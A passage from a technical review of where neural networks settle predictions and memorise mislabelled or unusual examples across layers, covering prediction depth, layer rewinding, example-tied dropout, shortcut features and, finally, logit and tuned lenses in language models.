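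Another option is to keep the suspicious images and ask more people to label them. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) recommends collecting several labels for rare examples, arguing that dropping them hurts generalisation and that noise-handling methods can fail when there are few similar examples. Agreement on a different class suggests that the original label is wrong, while disagreement among the annotators suggests that the image is ambiguous. If they all confirm the original label, the image is probably a valid example of a kind that the network has rarely seen.

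## How much of the pattern comes from the data and how much from training

The prediction for an image can settle in an early layer because the image resembles others of its class regardless of training, or because the early layers learned to group it with them. Prediction depth does not distinguish between these two causes.

### Images that settle at the input

The data explanation is that an image's neighbours in raw pixels already share its class. It fits Fashion MNIST best, because most of that dataset's images settle at the input. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), who introduced the dataset in *Fashion-MNIST*, classified about 85% of the test images correctly with a nearest-neighbour vote on the pixels, using 5 or 9 neighbours and no network. ResNet18 reached 93% in the 2021 study, only about 8 points higher.

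The way Xiao and colleagues prepared the pictures probably helps predictions settle early. They started from professional photographs of the front of each product, trimmed the background, scaled the longest side to 28 pixels and centred the result. If the shirts appeared at random positions in a larger frame, far fewer would match pixel by pixel, and the network's predictions for them would probably settle later, even though the task would be no harder for a person.

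A depth of 0 depends on the trained network as well as the pixels, because every later vote must also match the final answer. The ostriches in CIFAR-10 show that later layers can overturn a correct early vote. A depth of 0 therefore shows that a grouping was present at the input and that no layer disturbed it. It does not show that the network recognised the image at the input, or that it could do without its later layers. Researchers studying early processing could leave out images with a depth of 0, or compare each image's depth with its depth in an untrained network of the same design.

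Much of what is easy for deep networks is also easy for models without hidden layers. *Beyond Distribution Shift* trained sets of linear models on five datasets and found that ranking the datasets by the models' average uncertainty gave the same order as ranking them by average prediction depth. *Do deep neural networks learn shallow learnable examples first?*, a 2019 paper by Mangalam and Prabhu, made a similar comparison for single images. According to *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), the paper found that deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 first learn the images that shallow models can also classify, and only then the harder ones.

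But pixel similarity does not fully determine depth. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* reports that some CIFAR-10 images were easy for people and had pixel neighbours mostly of their own class, yet VGG16's votes became consistent only in later layers. Many of these images had text or a cluttered background, sometimes with people in it. If the vote is right at the input and the final answer is also right, a large depth comes from the network's own processing, because some layer moved the image away from its class and a later one moved it back.

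### The order of learning

The training explanation starts from the observation that networks learn some images sooner than others. Write $\hat{y}_t(x)$ for the network's prediction after $t$ training steps, $T$ for the last step and $\hat{y}(x)$ for the final prediction. The iteration learned is

$$\mathrm{IL}(x) = \min\{\, t : \hat{y}_s(x) = \hat{y}(x) \text{ for every } s \text{ from } t \text{ to } T \,\}.$$

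The iteration learned follows the same rule as prediction depth, with training steps in place of layers. If a network's predictions for a picture at five checkpoints are dog, cat, dog, cat and cat, it learned the picture at the fourth checkpoint. As with prediction depth, the final prediction can be wrong, and held-out images also have an iteration learned.

Baldock and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two measures in all four datasets, for both training and held-out images. On average, networks learn images with small depths earlier. The accuracy curves for CIFAR-10 with randomised labels fit this result, since they look similar over training steps and over layers. But that comparison is by eye, and it covers only the shapes of the curves, because there is no natural way to match 15,000 training steps to 15 probes.

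An image that resembles many others could be both quick to learn and quick to settle, so the correlation does not show that learning an image early causes its prediction to settle early. For example, if typicality had a correlation of 0.9 with each measure and nothing else connected them, the measures would have a correlation of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ with each other. The measures may also be correlated because both compare earlier answers with the same final answer. If a ship is mislabelled "frog", neither the first training steps nor the first layers are likely to give that final answer.

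Held-out images make a direct link even less plausible, because the network never trains on them and whatever it learns early about them must come from other images. A more direct test, which Baldock and colleagues did not try, would be to hold back some typical images, and everything similar to them, until late in training, and then check whether the network's predictions for the typical images settle in later layers.

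The order in which networks learn examples depends on both the data and the training method. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that networks with different architectures start by learning the same examples on many image benchmarks and one text benchmark, which suggests that the order depends on the data. They also built synthetic datasets on which the shared order disappeared, and showed that other learning methods can learn the same real data in a different order.

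### Why networks learn random labels late

Stephenson and colleagues derived one reason for the order from the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. Take a weight in the last layer that connects one number in the embedding, called a feature, to the score for class $c$. Let $\phi(x)$ be the feature's value for image $x$ and $\bar{\phi}$ its average over the training images, and let $y_c(x)$ be 1 if the given label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. At the start of training, the network gives all classes about the same probability. If the classes are also equally common, the gradient is approximately

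$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} \approx -\big\langle\, y_c(x)\,\big(\phi(x) - \bar{\phi}\big) \,\big\rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and the angle brackets mean an average over all training images. Training moves the weight in the opposite direction to the gradient. The weight therefore rises if images labelled $c$ tend to have above-average values of the feature.

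Suppose a feature averages 0.5 over all images and 0.9 over ships. Each correctly labelled ship then raises the weight towards "ship" by an average amount proportional to 0.4, and these contributions add up. When 40% of 50,000 labels are redrawn at random, each class receives about 2,000 images. Those labelled "frog" are a random mixture of all the classes, so some are above average on the feature, others are below it, and their contributions nearly cancel. If the feature has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average left over is typically about $0.3/\sqrt{2000} \approx 0.007$, some 60 times smaller than for the ships, and it shrinks further as the dataset grows.

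Measurements on VGG-16 agreed with this. Early in training, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels was much larger for correctly labelled images than for those with redrawn labels. By the last phase, the two groups contributed similar amounts to the total gradient. This is plausible because images that the network already fits well produce little gradient, so those it has not yet fitted make up a larger share of the total.

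Training on easy examples can also push the network away from a wrong label. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) found in a simple experiment that the loss on difficult examples rose during the first training steps, which suggests that their gradients contradicted those of the easy examples. The ship labelled "frog" would be such a case. As the network learns from other ships, it becomes more confident that this picture is a ship, so its loss on the label "frog" grows.

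*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) extends the idea beyond random labels and defines easy examples as those whose gradients align with those of many other examples. A model trained on hard ImageNet examples got only 17% of the easy ones right, while a model trained on other easy examples got 71%. Easy images therefore seem to share something that hard images mostly lack. Difficulty in this sense depends on both the rest of the dataset and the network's starting weights. Other researchers have constructed starting weights that make normally easy examples significantly harder to learn.

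Stephenson and colleagues derived the gradient argument only for the start of training, when the network is still close to a linear function of its input, and for updates computed on the whole dataset at once. More importantly, the same cancellation happens in every layer, so it explains why networks learn random labels late in training but not why the images with those labels regroup only in the last layers. Gradients had similar sizes in early and late layers although the layers behaved very differently, and Stephenson and colleagues list this mismatch among the surprises that need further work.

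### Which layers stabilise first

The two orders would be easier to connect if early layers finished learning before late ones. What a network learned first in training would then be available from its early layers, and what it learned last would change only the late ones. Baldock and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found early layers do finish first, and present this as consistent with their own results.

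Whether early layers stabilise first depends on what one measures. Stephenson and colleagues found that the embeddings of early layers stabilise first, in agreement with those studies. But when they replaced one layer's trained weights with its weights from earlier in training, the effect on training accuracy indicated that early layers take longer than deeper ones to reach their final weights.

Both can be true because different embeddings can group the images in the same way. Suppose that, late in training, an early layer swaps the two numbers in every embedding, so that an image of a clock moves from (1, 2) to (2, 1). All the distances stay the same, and so does every nearest-neighbour vote. But the next layer has adapted to the new order, so restoring the early layer's old weights would give it input it can no longer use. The groups that a probe detects can therefore be final while the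 weights that produce them are still changing. Stephenson and colleagues did not test this possible explanation.

### Margins and an attempt to change the depth

Besides the output margin, the gap between the two highest class scores, Baldock and colleagues related depth to the input margin, which is the size of the smallest change to the pixels that would change the predicted class. Finding it exactly is difficult, so they estimated it for an image with predicted class $i$ as

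$$\gamma(x) \approx \min_{j \ne i} \frac{|z_i - z_j|}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_i - z_j) \rVert},$$

where $z_i$ is the score for class $i$ and the denominator measures how fast the gap between two scores changes as the pixels change. If "clock" leads "plate" by 2 points and the gap can shrink by at most 4 points per unit of change in the pixels, the input margin is about 0.5.

They averaged both margins over 25 VGG16 networks for each CIFAR-10 test image. Depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the logarithm of the input margin, almost the same as the −0.70 for the output margin. Images whose predictions settle in early layers tend to be further from the point where the prediction would change. The two results are not independent, because the input margin also has a gap between scores as its numerator. Each correlation leaves about half of the variation in depth unexplained.

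To go beyond correlation, Baldock and colleagues changed the training so that it would no longer encourage large output margins, and checked whether the classes separated in later layers. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in a correct answer. They replaced it with a loss that is zero as soon as the answer is correct:

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{j \ne i} \max(0,\; z_j - z_i),$$

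where $i$ is now the given label. (Their paper prints the difference the other way round, which would penalise correct answers and contradict their own description.) They also replaced stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of images, with very small steps computed on all the images at once. This is slow, so they used only 4,096 training images, half of horses and half of deer.

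| Loss | Updates | Mean accuracy | Mean output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Small batches (control) | 87.6% | 16 |
| Cross-entropy | All images at once | 86.7% | 11 |
| New loss | Small batches | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| New loss | All images at once | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

The network with both changes was the only one that did not separate the classes accurately until its last layers. In earlier layers, its probes were barely more accurate than those in an untrained network. The images and architecture were the same in all four conditions, so this result is the best evidence that where classes separate depends on training and not on the data alone.

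It is much weaker evidence that small margins cause late separation, because the network with both changes was also far less accurate. Guessing gives 50% with two classes, so its 69.5% is about half as far above chance as the control's 87.6%. A network that has learned few general features of horses and deer may have to separate its training images near the output, whatever its margins. A useful comparison would be an ordinarily trained network with the same low accuracy, such as one trained on fewer images.

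In the third row of the table, the new loss with small batches cut the output margin by a factor of more than 250, yet the classes did not separate late. This also counts against a simple link between a small margin and late separation. Dividing the last layer's weights by 80,000 would shrink the control's margin from 16 to 0.0002 without changing any vote before that layer. Baldock and colleagues acknowledge that many unknown factors could contribute, and say that they "simply report the intervention and the outcome". They report probe accuracies here rather than the depths of single images.

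### Shortcuts also settle early

*Beyond Distribution Shift* changed the data instead. It added a white patch to each picture in KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. The patch's position depended on the class. A VGG16 trained on these pictures had a mean prediction depth of 1.06, compared with 5.25 for one trained on the originals. The first network classified only about 8% of the original pictures correctly, slightly worse than guessing, while the second classified about 98% correctly. The first network's early answers were right during training because of the patch, and it had learned almost nothing useful about the characters.

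Chest X-rays of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, are a real example. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a drain in the picture often means the patient has already been diagnosed. The mean depth in a DenseNet-121 was 53.43 when all the patients with the condition had drains and 75.33 when none did. The network's AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) was 0.94 for telling patients with drains from healthy people, but 0.74 for patients without drains, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful. Another network produced the drain labels, so some are probably wrong.

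Backgrounds can have the same effect. In one experiment, 90% of the training pictures showed cows on grass or birds on water. A ResNet-18 reached 97.2% accuracy on these pictures but 59.9% on test pictures of cows on water and birds on grass. Training on equal numbers of each combination raised the test accuracy to 80.2% and shifted the predictions towards later layers, so in this case a larger average depth went with better performance on new data.

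A feature that happens to correlate with a class is not always harmful. *Beyond Distribution Shift* tested this by stacking two pictures, each enough to identify the class. The upper picture was the shortcut. After training a ResNet18 on the pairs, the researchers blanked out the upper picture and measured accuracy on the lower one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Upper picture (its mean depth) | Lower picture (its mean depth) | Accuracy on the lower picture alone |
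|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 98.95% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5) | 98.30% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | KMNIST (5) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with patch (1.1) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

The network relied on whichever picture had the smaller mean depth. This pattern was less consistent in the last pair, where the depths were closest and the accuracy varied greatly between runs. Blanking out half of the input cannot explain the failures, because it did no harm when the upper picture was the harder one. The linear models' order of difficulty would have given the same six predictions, so these results do not require a measure based on layers.

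The depths can still give an early warning that a network is using a shortcut. In the chest X-ray network, peaks at layers 4 and 40 were visible after the first pass through the training data and stayed about the same size, while a peak at layer 88 grew as the network learned harder images. Accuracy alone did not reveal the shortcut. But a peak in the early layers does not prove there is a shortcut, since small garden birds in CIFAR-10 also settle in early layers. Such a peak is suspicious mainly when people know the task is difficult, as detecting a collapsed lung is for radiologists.

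## Whether late-settled examples are stored in late layers

When a network has fitted a photograph of a ship labelled "frog", a k-NN probe usually predicts "ship" from the early layers and "frog" only near the output. This pattern could suggest that the last few layers store the wrong label. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested that idea in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, describing it as a common belief and citing Baldock and colleagues and Stephenson and colleagues.

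### From readable to stored

The belief rests on an argument with three steps:

1. The given label of a mislabelled training image becomes readable only in late layers.
2. A label becomes readable at the layer whose weights store it.
3. Late layers therefore store the given labels of mislabelled images.

The k-NN probes and the geometric analysis support the observation in step 1, at least for random labels, but not the assumption in step 2 that a label is stored where it becomes readable.

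Testing that assumption requires a more exact definition of "stored". Here, a layer stores a wrong label if the network can output that label only because of something the layer's weights learned from the mislabelled example. A researcher can test this by replacing the layer's weights with weights that never learned from the example and checking whether the network still gives the wrong label. Probing cannot test this because it leaves all the weights unchanged.

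A label can be readable in one layer and stored in another. Suppose, for example, that an early layer represents each picture with two numbers, and the next layer multiplies the second number by 100.

| Pictures | Early layer | Next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Three ships | (10, 0), (11, 0), (12, 0) | (10, 0), (11, 0), (12, 0) |
| Three frogs | (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) | (0, 100), (1, 100), (2, 100) |
| A ship labelled "frog" | (10, 1) | (10, 100) |

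The early weights give the mislabelled ship a 1 as its second number because they were trained on it with the label "frog". This 1 is too small to change a k-NN probe's prediction at the early layer, where the picture's three nearest neighbours are all ships. At the next layer, its three nearest neighbours are all frogs, so the probe switches to "frog", even though that layer applies the same multiplication to every picture and contains nothing specific to this one. A linear probe could have detected the 1 at the early layer, just as logistic regression reproduced every training label after the first convolution of VGG16.

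Labels can even become readable in the late layers of a network that does not store them. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with the usual labels. They also gave each image a second label, picked at random from 100,000, and trained a small extra classifier to predict it from the network's embeddings. Errors on the random labels changed only the extra classifier's weights, so the network could not learn them.

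By the end of training, an extra classifier on the final embedding predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. With one classifier after each of the network's 12 blocks, accuracy was near zero after the first block and high after the later ones. The extra classifiers stored the random labels, and accuracy rose because a simple classifier could tell individual images apart more easily at greater depth. Becker and colleagues instead interpret the rise as showing where the network memorises.

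When training penalised the network if the classifier on the last block succeeded, the labels could be read less accurately from the last few blocks and more accurately from blocks 2 to 6. The layer at which image-specific information becomes readable therefore depends partly on the training objective.

### Rewinding the last convolution

The main evidence for storage in late layers comes from an experiment that changed the weights. Stephenson and colleagues took their VGG-16 that had fitted CIFAR-100 with half the labels redrawn. They then "rewound" one layer, replacing its final weights with its weights from an earlier point in training, and left the other layers unchanged.

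Fitting the redrawn labels had reduced the network's accuracy on test images. Rewinding only the last convolution to an earlier checkpoint brought accuracy back to more than 90% of the best reached during training, even though the three dense layers after it kept their final weights. When early layers were rewound instead, test accuracy got closer to its final level the later the checkpoint was, with no earlier peak.

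Two other networks gave similar results. In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy. In ResNet-18, rewinding the last two layers had an effect. The final layer worked best with its random weights from before training, so training it had apparently lowered accuracy on new images.

This is good evidence that late layers cause much of the damage that wrong labels do to predictions on new images, but weaker evidence that late layers store the labels. In the invented case, suppose the later layer at first relied on the first number, which also separates ships from frogs, and began to amplify the second number only late in training. Rewinding that layer would make the network call the mislabelled ship "ship" again and correct its prediction for any new ship that the early layer had accidentally marked with a 1. But the early layer's output would still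 contain the mark.

### Looking for the wrong labels layer by layer

Maini and colleagues measured accuracy on the mislabelled images. They changed 10% of the training labels to a wrong class, then trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN for 50 passes through the data.

They first compared the gradients from correctly labelled and mislabelled images in each layer. The mislabelled images did not contribute much more than the correctly labelled ones in any layer. The totals were about equal even though there were nine times as many correctly labelled images, so a typical mislabelled image had a much larger influence. The two groups also pushed the weights in nearly opposite directions. For most of the time that the network was learning the wrong labels, the cosine similarity between their gradients was below −0.75 in every layer, where −1 means exactly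 opposite.

This result says less about storage than it seems to. Let $g_c$ be a layer's total gradient from the correctly labelled images and $g_n$ its total gradient from the mislabelled ones. Then

$$\big|\,\lVert g_c\rVert - \lVert g_n\rVert\,\big| \;\le\; \lVert g_c + g_n\rVert.$$

Maini and colleagues found that the combined gradient was much smaller than the gradient from either the correctly labelled or the mislabelled examples alone. The two gradients must therefore be nearly equal in size and nearly opposite in direction throughout the network. This does not show how much each layer ends up storing about the wrong labels.

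Rewinding, which returns a layer's weights to values saved earlier in training, gave more direct evidence. The networks predicted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels until the 30th pass, so weights saved before then could hold little information about most of them. But when Maini and colleagues put such weights back into one of the final layers, the network still predicted most of the wrong labels. The layers that mattered most for predicting these labels varied with the network and the dataset. In ResNet-50, they were the third group of layers on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. These layers also tended to matter for correctly labelled images, so rewinding them may just have harmed the network's predictions in general.

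To get around this problem, Maini and colleagues reset one layer of a ResNet-9 to its random starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, accuracy on the mislabelled images, measured against their wrong labels, returned to nearly 100%. The network again classified the ship labelled "frog" as a frog, even though the reset layer was retrained without that image, so the other layers must have contained enough information to produce the wrong label.

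### Why retraining is one-way evidence

If the wrong labels return after retraining, the reset layer was not needed to store them, but if they don't return, the result is inconclusive. In the invented case, a reset later layer trained only on the six correctly labelled pictures could learn to amplify the second number, and the network would label the mislabelled ship "frog" again. The layer could equally learn to use the first number, which separates the six pictures just as well, and the network would then label the ship correctly. The early layer's mark is the same in both cases, so a correct label after retraining would not show that the later layer had stored the wrong one.

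Similarly, when Maini and colleagues retrained layer 5 on MNIST, accuracy on the mislabelled images passed 70% partway through but ended below 10%. They saw other such cases at several noise levels, and they count a high point during retraining as enough to show that a layer is redundant. This means choosing the most favourable moment, but it is reasonable because about 6,000 of the 60,000 training images had wrong labels, and a layer that had never trained on those images could not produce 70% of their labels by luck.

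The results do not rule out storage in particular layers. Maini and colleagues write that layers 4 and 5 were important for memorising mislabelled examples, though by their own rule a failure to recover cannot prove this. They also reset only one layer at a time. If each of the last three layers contained enough information to produce the wrong labels, resetting any one of them would change little, even if the early layers contained none of it. Resetting all three together would test this.

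### How many neurons it takes to change a prediction

Maini and colleagues also looked at units smaller than layers. For each of 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, they found the neuron in a ResNet-9 that mattered most to the prediction, switched it off, and repeated this until the prediction changed. In convolutional layers, they treated a whole channel, the output of one filter over the entire image, as a neuron. They favoured neurons whose removal would do little harm to predictions on other images.

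Removing an average of 5.1 neurons changed the prediction for a mislabelled image, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. For more than 90% of the mislabelled images, removing fewer than 10 was enough. The neurons were spread over many layers, and the spread was similar for both groups. Removing the neurons for a mislabelled image reduced the network's accuracy on other training images less than removing those for a correctly labelled one.

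Maini and colleagues conclude that a few scattered neurons are responsible for each memorised label. Another explanation is that mislabelled images lie closer to the point where the prediction changes, so any small disturbance is enough to change it. Comparing mislabelled and correctly labelled images with the same output margin would help to distinguish these explanations. Either way, the count is useful for finding wrong labels. It gave an AUC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, slightly below that of forgetting time.

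### Example-tied dropout

The same researchers then tried to control where a network memorises. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons during training. In their version, example-tied dropout, a fixed share of the neurons in each layer is always active and must work for all images. Each training image also has its own small set of extra neurons, which can adapt to that image because they are active only when the network trains on it. After training, the researchers switched off all the extra neurons.

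| | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, before | 99.9% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, after | 90.8% | 3.1% | 82.7% |
| MNIST, before | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, after | 99.2% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| SVHN, before | 99.9% | 99.6% | 89.5% |
| SVHN, after | 95.8% | 1.4% | 89.6% |

For mislabelled images, accuracy here means how often the network predicts the wrong label it was trained on. With the extra neurons turned off, the network still misclassified 17.3% of CIFAR-10 test images. If such a mistake matches a mislabelled image's random wrong label one time in nine, a network that had memorised none of the wrong labels would still predict about 1.9% of them, which is close to the measured 3.1%.

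The method worked across 12 combinations of settings on CIFAR-10, reducing accuracy on the mislabelled images to between 2.8% and 6.9%. With ordinary dropout or fewer connections, the network still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels.

Among the training images that kept their original labels, most of those the network got wrong without its extra neurons were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled. Baldock and colleagues found that these kinds of image settle late. The experiment shows that training can direct memorisation into chosen neurons, but not that ordinary training does so. It is also not evidence for storage in early or late layers, because every layer had extra neurons.

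### Unusual images with correct labels

A wrong label is an extreme case, so Maini and colleagues repeated some of their tests on unusual images with correct labels. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 without added noise, and chose images with a consistency score below 0.5.

The rewinding results again suggested that memorisation was spread over several layers. In the retraining test, each layer of a ResNet-9 was reset in turn and retrained only on typical images. Whichever layer was reset, accuracy on the unusual images reached about 100% at some point during retraining. General rules learned from typical images probably account for part of this, since unusual images share features with typical ones of the same class. But models trained without the unusual images classified them correctly less than half the time. The other layers must therefore have kept something specific to these images, so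 no single layer, early or late, was needed to store them.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies by Stephenson and colleagues and Maini and colleagues differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome after changing a layer | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy on mislabelled training images |
| Labels altered | 50%, sometimes back to the true class | 10% in the main tests, always to a wrong class |
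| Datasets | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN |
| Networks | VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet-18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, small vision transformer |
| Passes through the data | 1,000 | 50 |

The difference in outcome could explain much of the conflict, because a late layer can damage predictions on new images without being the only place that stores the wrong labels. In Stephenson and colleagues' own training-accuracy curves, early weights settled more slowly, which suggests that fitting the redrawn labels depended on early layers too. But those curves combine correct and redrawn labels.

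The networks may also really differ. With half of CIFAR-100's 50,000 labels redrawn, a network has about 25,000 random labels to fit, compared with 5,000 in the main CIFAR-10 experiment by Maini and colleagues. Training for 1,000 passes also gives late layers much more time to fit these labels. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, are a less likely explanation. They let information bypass a rewound layer in a ResNet, and VGG-16 has none, but rewinding late layers also helped the ResNet-18.

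An experiment could settle most of this by training the same VGG-16 and ResNet at both noise levels and for both lengths of training, then resetting groups of early or late layers and retraining them on correctly labelled images only. After each change, it would measure test accuracy, how often the network gives mislabelled images their given labels, and how often it gives them their true ones. If the wrong labels return after all the late layers are reset together and retrained, those layers did not need to store them. If the labels never return, even after repeated retraining from different starting weights, storage in late layers becomes more likely but not certain.

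Using several random seeds would be important. Attri and Guth (2026) found in *Memorization in image classification* that networks trained on the same random labels from different starting weights make different predictions on new images. If networks fit the same labels in different ways, they may also store them in different places.

The literature has not settled the question. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) lists evidence that memorization occurs in the last layers, evidence that it occurs in neurons scattered through the network, and a finding that the final classifier is not responsible for it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* also reports both the last-layer and scattered-neuron views.

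### Text classifiers

Dankers and Titov (2024) came closest to the missing experiment in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, a study of text. They fine-tuned four small 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, after changing 15% of the training labels to wrong ones. They also trained matching models on the original labels, so they could swap layers between a model that had memorised wrong labels and one that had not.

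Dankers and Titov first checked their methods on a problem with a known answer. They trained models in which the task with wrong labels could change only two of the 12 layers, then tried to find those two. Swapping layers and retraining them on correctly labelled examples each almost always pointed to one of the right layers. Probes trained to tell mislabelled examples from correct ones pointed to a right layer only slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. Dankers and Titov acknowledge that the test suits swapping and retraining particularly well because it also works layer by layer. Still, it shows directly that a probe can point to the wrong layer.

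In models where every layer could change, altering any single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. For the two tasks described in most detail, undoing it completely took 7 to 10 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, while the probes gave more weight to deeper layers. Replacing the bottom six layers kept the mislabelled examples from moving to their wrong class in all the tasks, but replacing the top six did so in only a few. In a larger, 24-layer model, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

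This doesn't prove that early layers store the labels. Replacing an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so it could disrupt a label stored in one of them. Dankers and Titov offer the related explanation that a change works better before the example has moved far from its original class.

To follow that movement, they measured where each mislabelled example lies between two classes. If $c_b$ is the average embedding of its original class, $c_a$ that of its given class and $h$ its own embedding, its relative distance from the given class is

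$$d = \frac{(c_a - h)\cdot(c_a - c_b)}{\lVert c_a - c_b\rVert^2}.$$

This measure is 1 at the average of the original class and 0 at the average of the given class. The mislabelled examples moved gradually towards the given class from the first layers onwards.

Such a gradual shift can reconcile the probe results with those of Maini and colleagues. Suppose a mislabelled example has distances of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 in successive layers. A vote among its neighbours may give the original class in the first three layers and the given class in the last two. But the early layers have already moved the example, and later layers can move it further using rules that work for every example. The given label then becomes readable late even though early weights contribute to it, and a late layer retrained on correct labels can produce that label again. Dankers and Titov measured groups of text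 examples, so the same movement has still to be shown for individual images in a ResNet.

The layer at which examples crossed to their given class depended on the task. Across tasks and models, the crossing tended to come later when the model generalised better (rank correlation 0.75). Dankers and Titov therefore see some truth in the idea that networks generalise first and memorise later, especially on tasks they learn well. If this also held for images, the conflict would be harder to explain, because the noisy CIFAR-100 task is harder than the tasks Maini and colleagues used and so should show earlier memorisation, not later.

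### True labels in networks that memorised wrong ones

If the network's early changes to a mislabelled picture are small, its true class should remain readable even after the network has learned to output the wrong one. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) confirmed this without altering any weights. (Their summary of the rewinding experiment by Stephenson and colleagues reverses it, crediting the recovery to the early layers.)

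One of the networks was a multilayer perceptron trained on MNIST with 40% of the labels redrawn at random. At a middle layer, a subspace probe built from the same corrupted labels predicted the true class for more than 90% of the training images. Only about 64% of the images still had their true labels, so the probe must have recovered the true class for at least 26 of every 36 altered images, or 72%. With 80% of the labels redrawn, the network classified 34% of test images correctly, while the probe reached over 80% in the later layers.

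In many networks, the same probe, applied to the later layers, also reproduced nearly all the corrupted training labels. A late layer can therefore encode the wrong labels of training images and still group new images mostly by their true class, so the two kinds of information don't have to be in separate parts of the network.

Ketha and Ramaswamy then rebuilt the probes using the true training labels, which the networks had never trained on. Even when every label the perceptron trained on had been redrawn, the probe on its last hidden layer classified 95% of MNIST test images correctly. The figures were 69% for a convolutional network on Fashion MNIST and 4% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%.

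Some of this information was already in the pixels. The 69% on Fashion MNIST is below the roughly 85% that Xiao and colleagues got from a nearest-neighbour vote on the raw images, so it shows only that the network preserved some of this information, and not that it learned anything useful about clothing. The survey by Wei and colleagues describes a stricter standard, called "benign memorisation", which requires a k-NN probe to do better on the trained network than on the same network before training. By that standard, networks can learn useful features from random labels when they train on altered copies of each image.

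Ketha and Ramaswamy also replaced the training labels with those recovered by their best probe and retrained the network for up to 30 passes through the data. In many cases this improved its accuracy on test images. They used a fifth of the correctly labelled test set to choose the best layer, so anyone using the method would need some images with reliable labels.

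## Whether language models use more layers for harder inputs

Baldock and colleagues studied only image classifiers, but they expected the same results in larger models, on larger datasets and in other tasks. They reasoned that the results come from how deep networks build representations in stages, which is not specific to images. They left testing this to later work, and researchers have since looked for the pattern in language models.

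A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. This is also classification, but with far more classes than CIFAR-100. The open model Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

### Reading the next word at each layer

Each layer of a language model adds something to the embedding it receives:

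$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

The embedding is therefore a running total, often called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the total and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score for each token. Since all the layers add to the same list of numbers, a researcher can apply this output step earlier:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U.$$

The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by a blogger called nostalgebraist, gives the prediction that the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Suppose the text so far is "Today is a sunny", and at some layer "the" has a score of 3 and "day" a score of 1, so the lens gives "the". If the next layer adds 4 to the score of "day" (ignoring normalisation), the lens switches to "day". If no later layer changes this prediction, it has settled at that layer.

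The logit lens needs no labelled examples, but it can fail badly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in more than half the layers of two models, the lens's top prediction was often the most recent input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favoured certain tokens throughout most of the network, because the early layers encode information somewhat differently from the way the output step decodes it.

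Their tuned lens first translates the embedding with a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$, fitted separately for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

Belrose and colleagues trained the translation to match the model's own final probabilities, not the true next token, so training does little to make the lens learn things the model doesn't use. They also removed directions from the embeddings in one layer of a small model, and found that the directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to most affect the model's output (rank correlation 0.89). But the translation can do some of the computation that later layers would do, so the tuned lens may give an answer before the model has put it into its final form. The layer at which a prediction settles therefore depends partly on the method used to measure it, as it does with k-NN and linear probes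 on images.

### Examples learned late and words that settle late

The closest test of the 2021 results used Pythia 12B, a language model with 143 published training checkpoints. On 11 multiple-choice tasks, Belrose and colleagues compared the iteration learned with prediction depth, which they calculated from the model's top answer at each layer. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on every task, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. These correlations were weaker than those for held-out images in VGG16, which were between 0.70 and 0.83.

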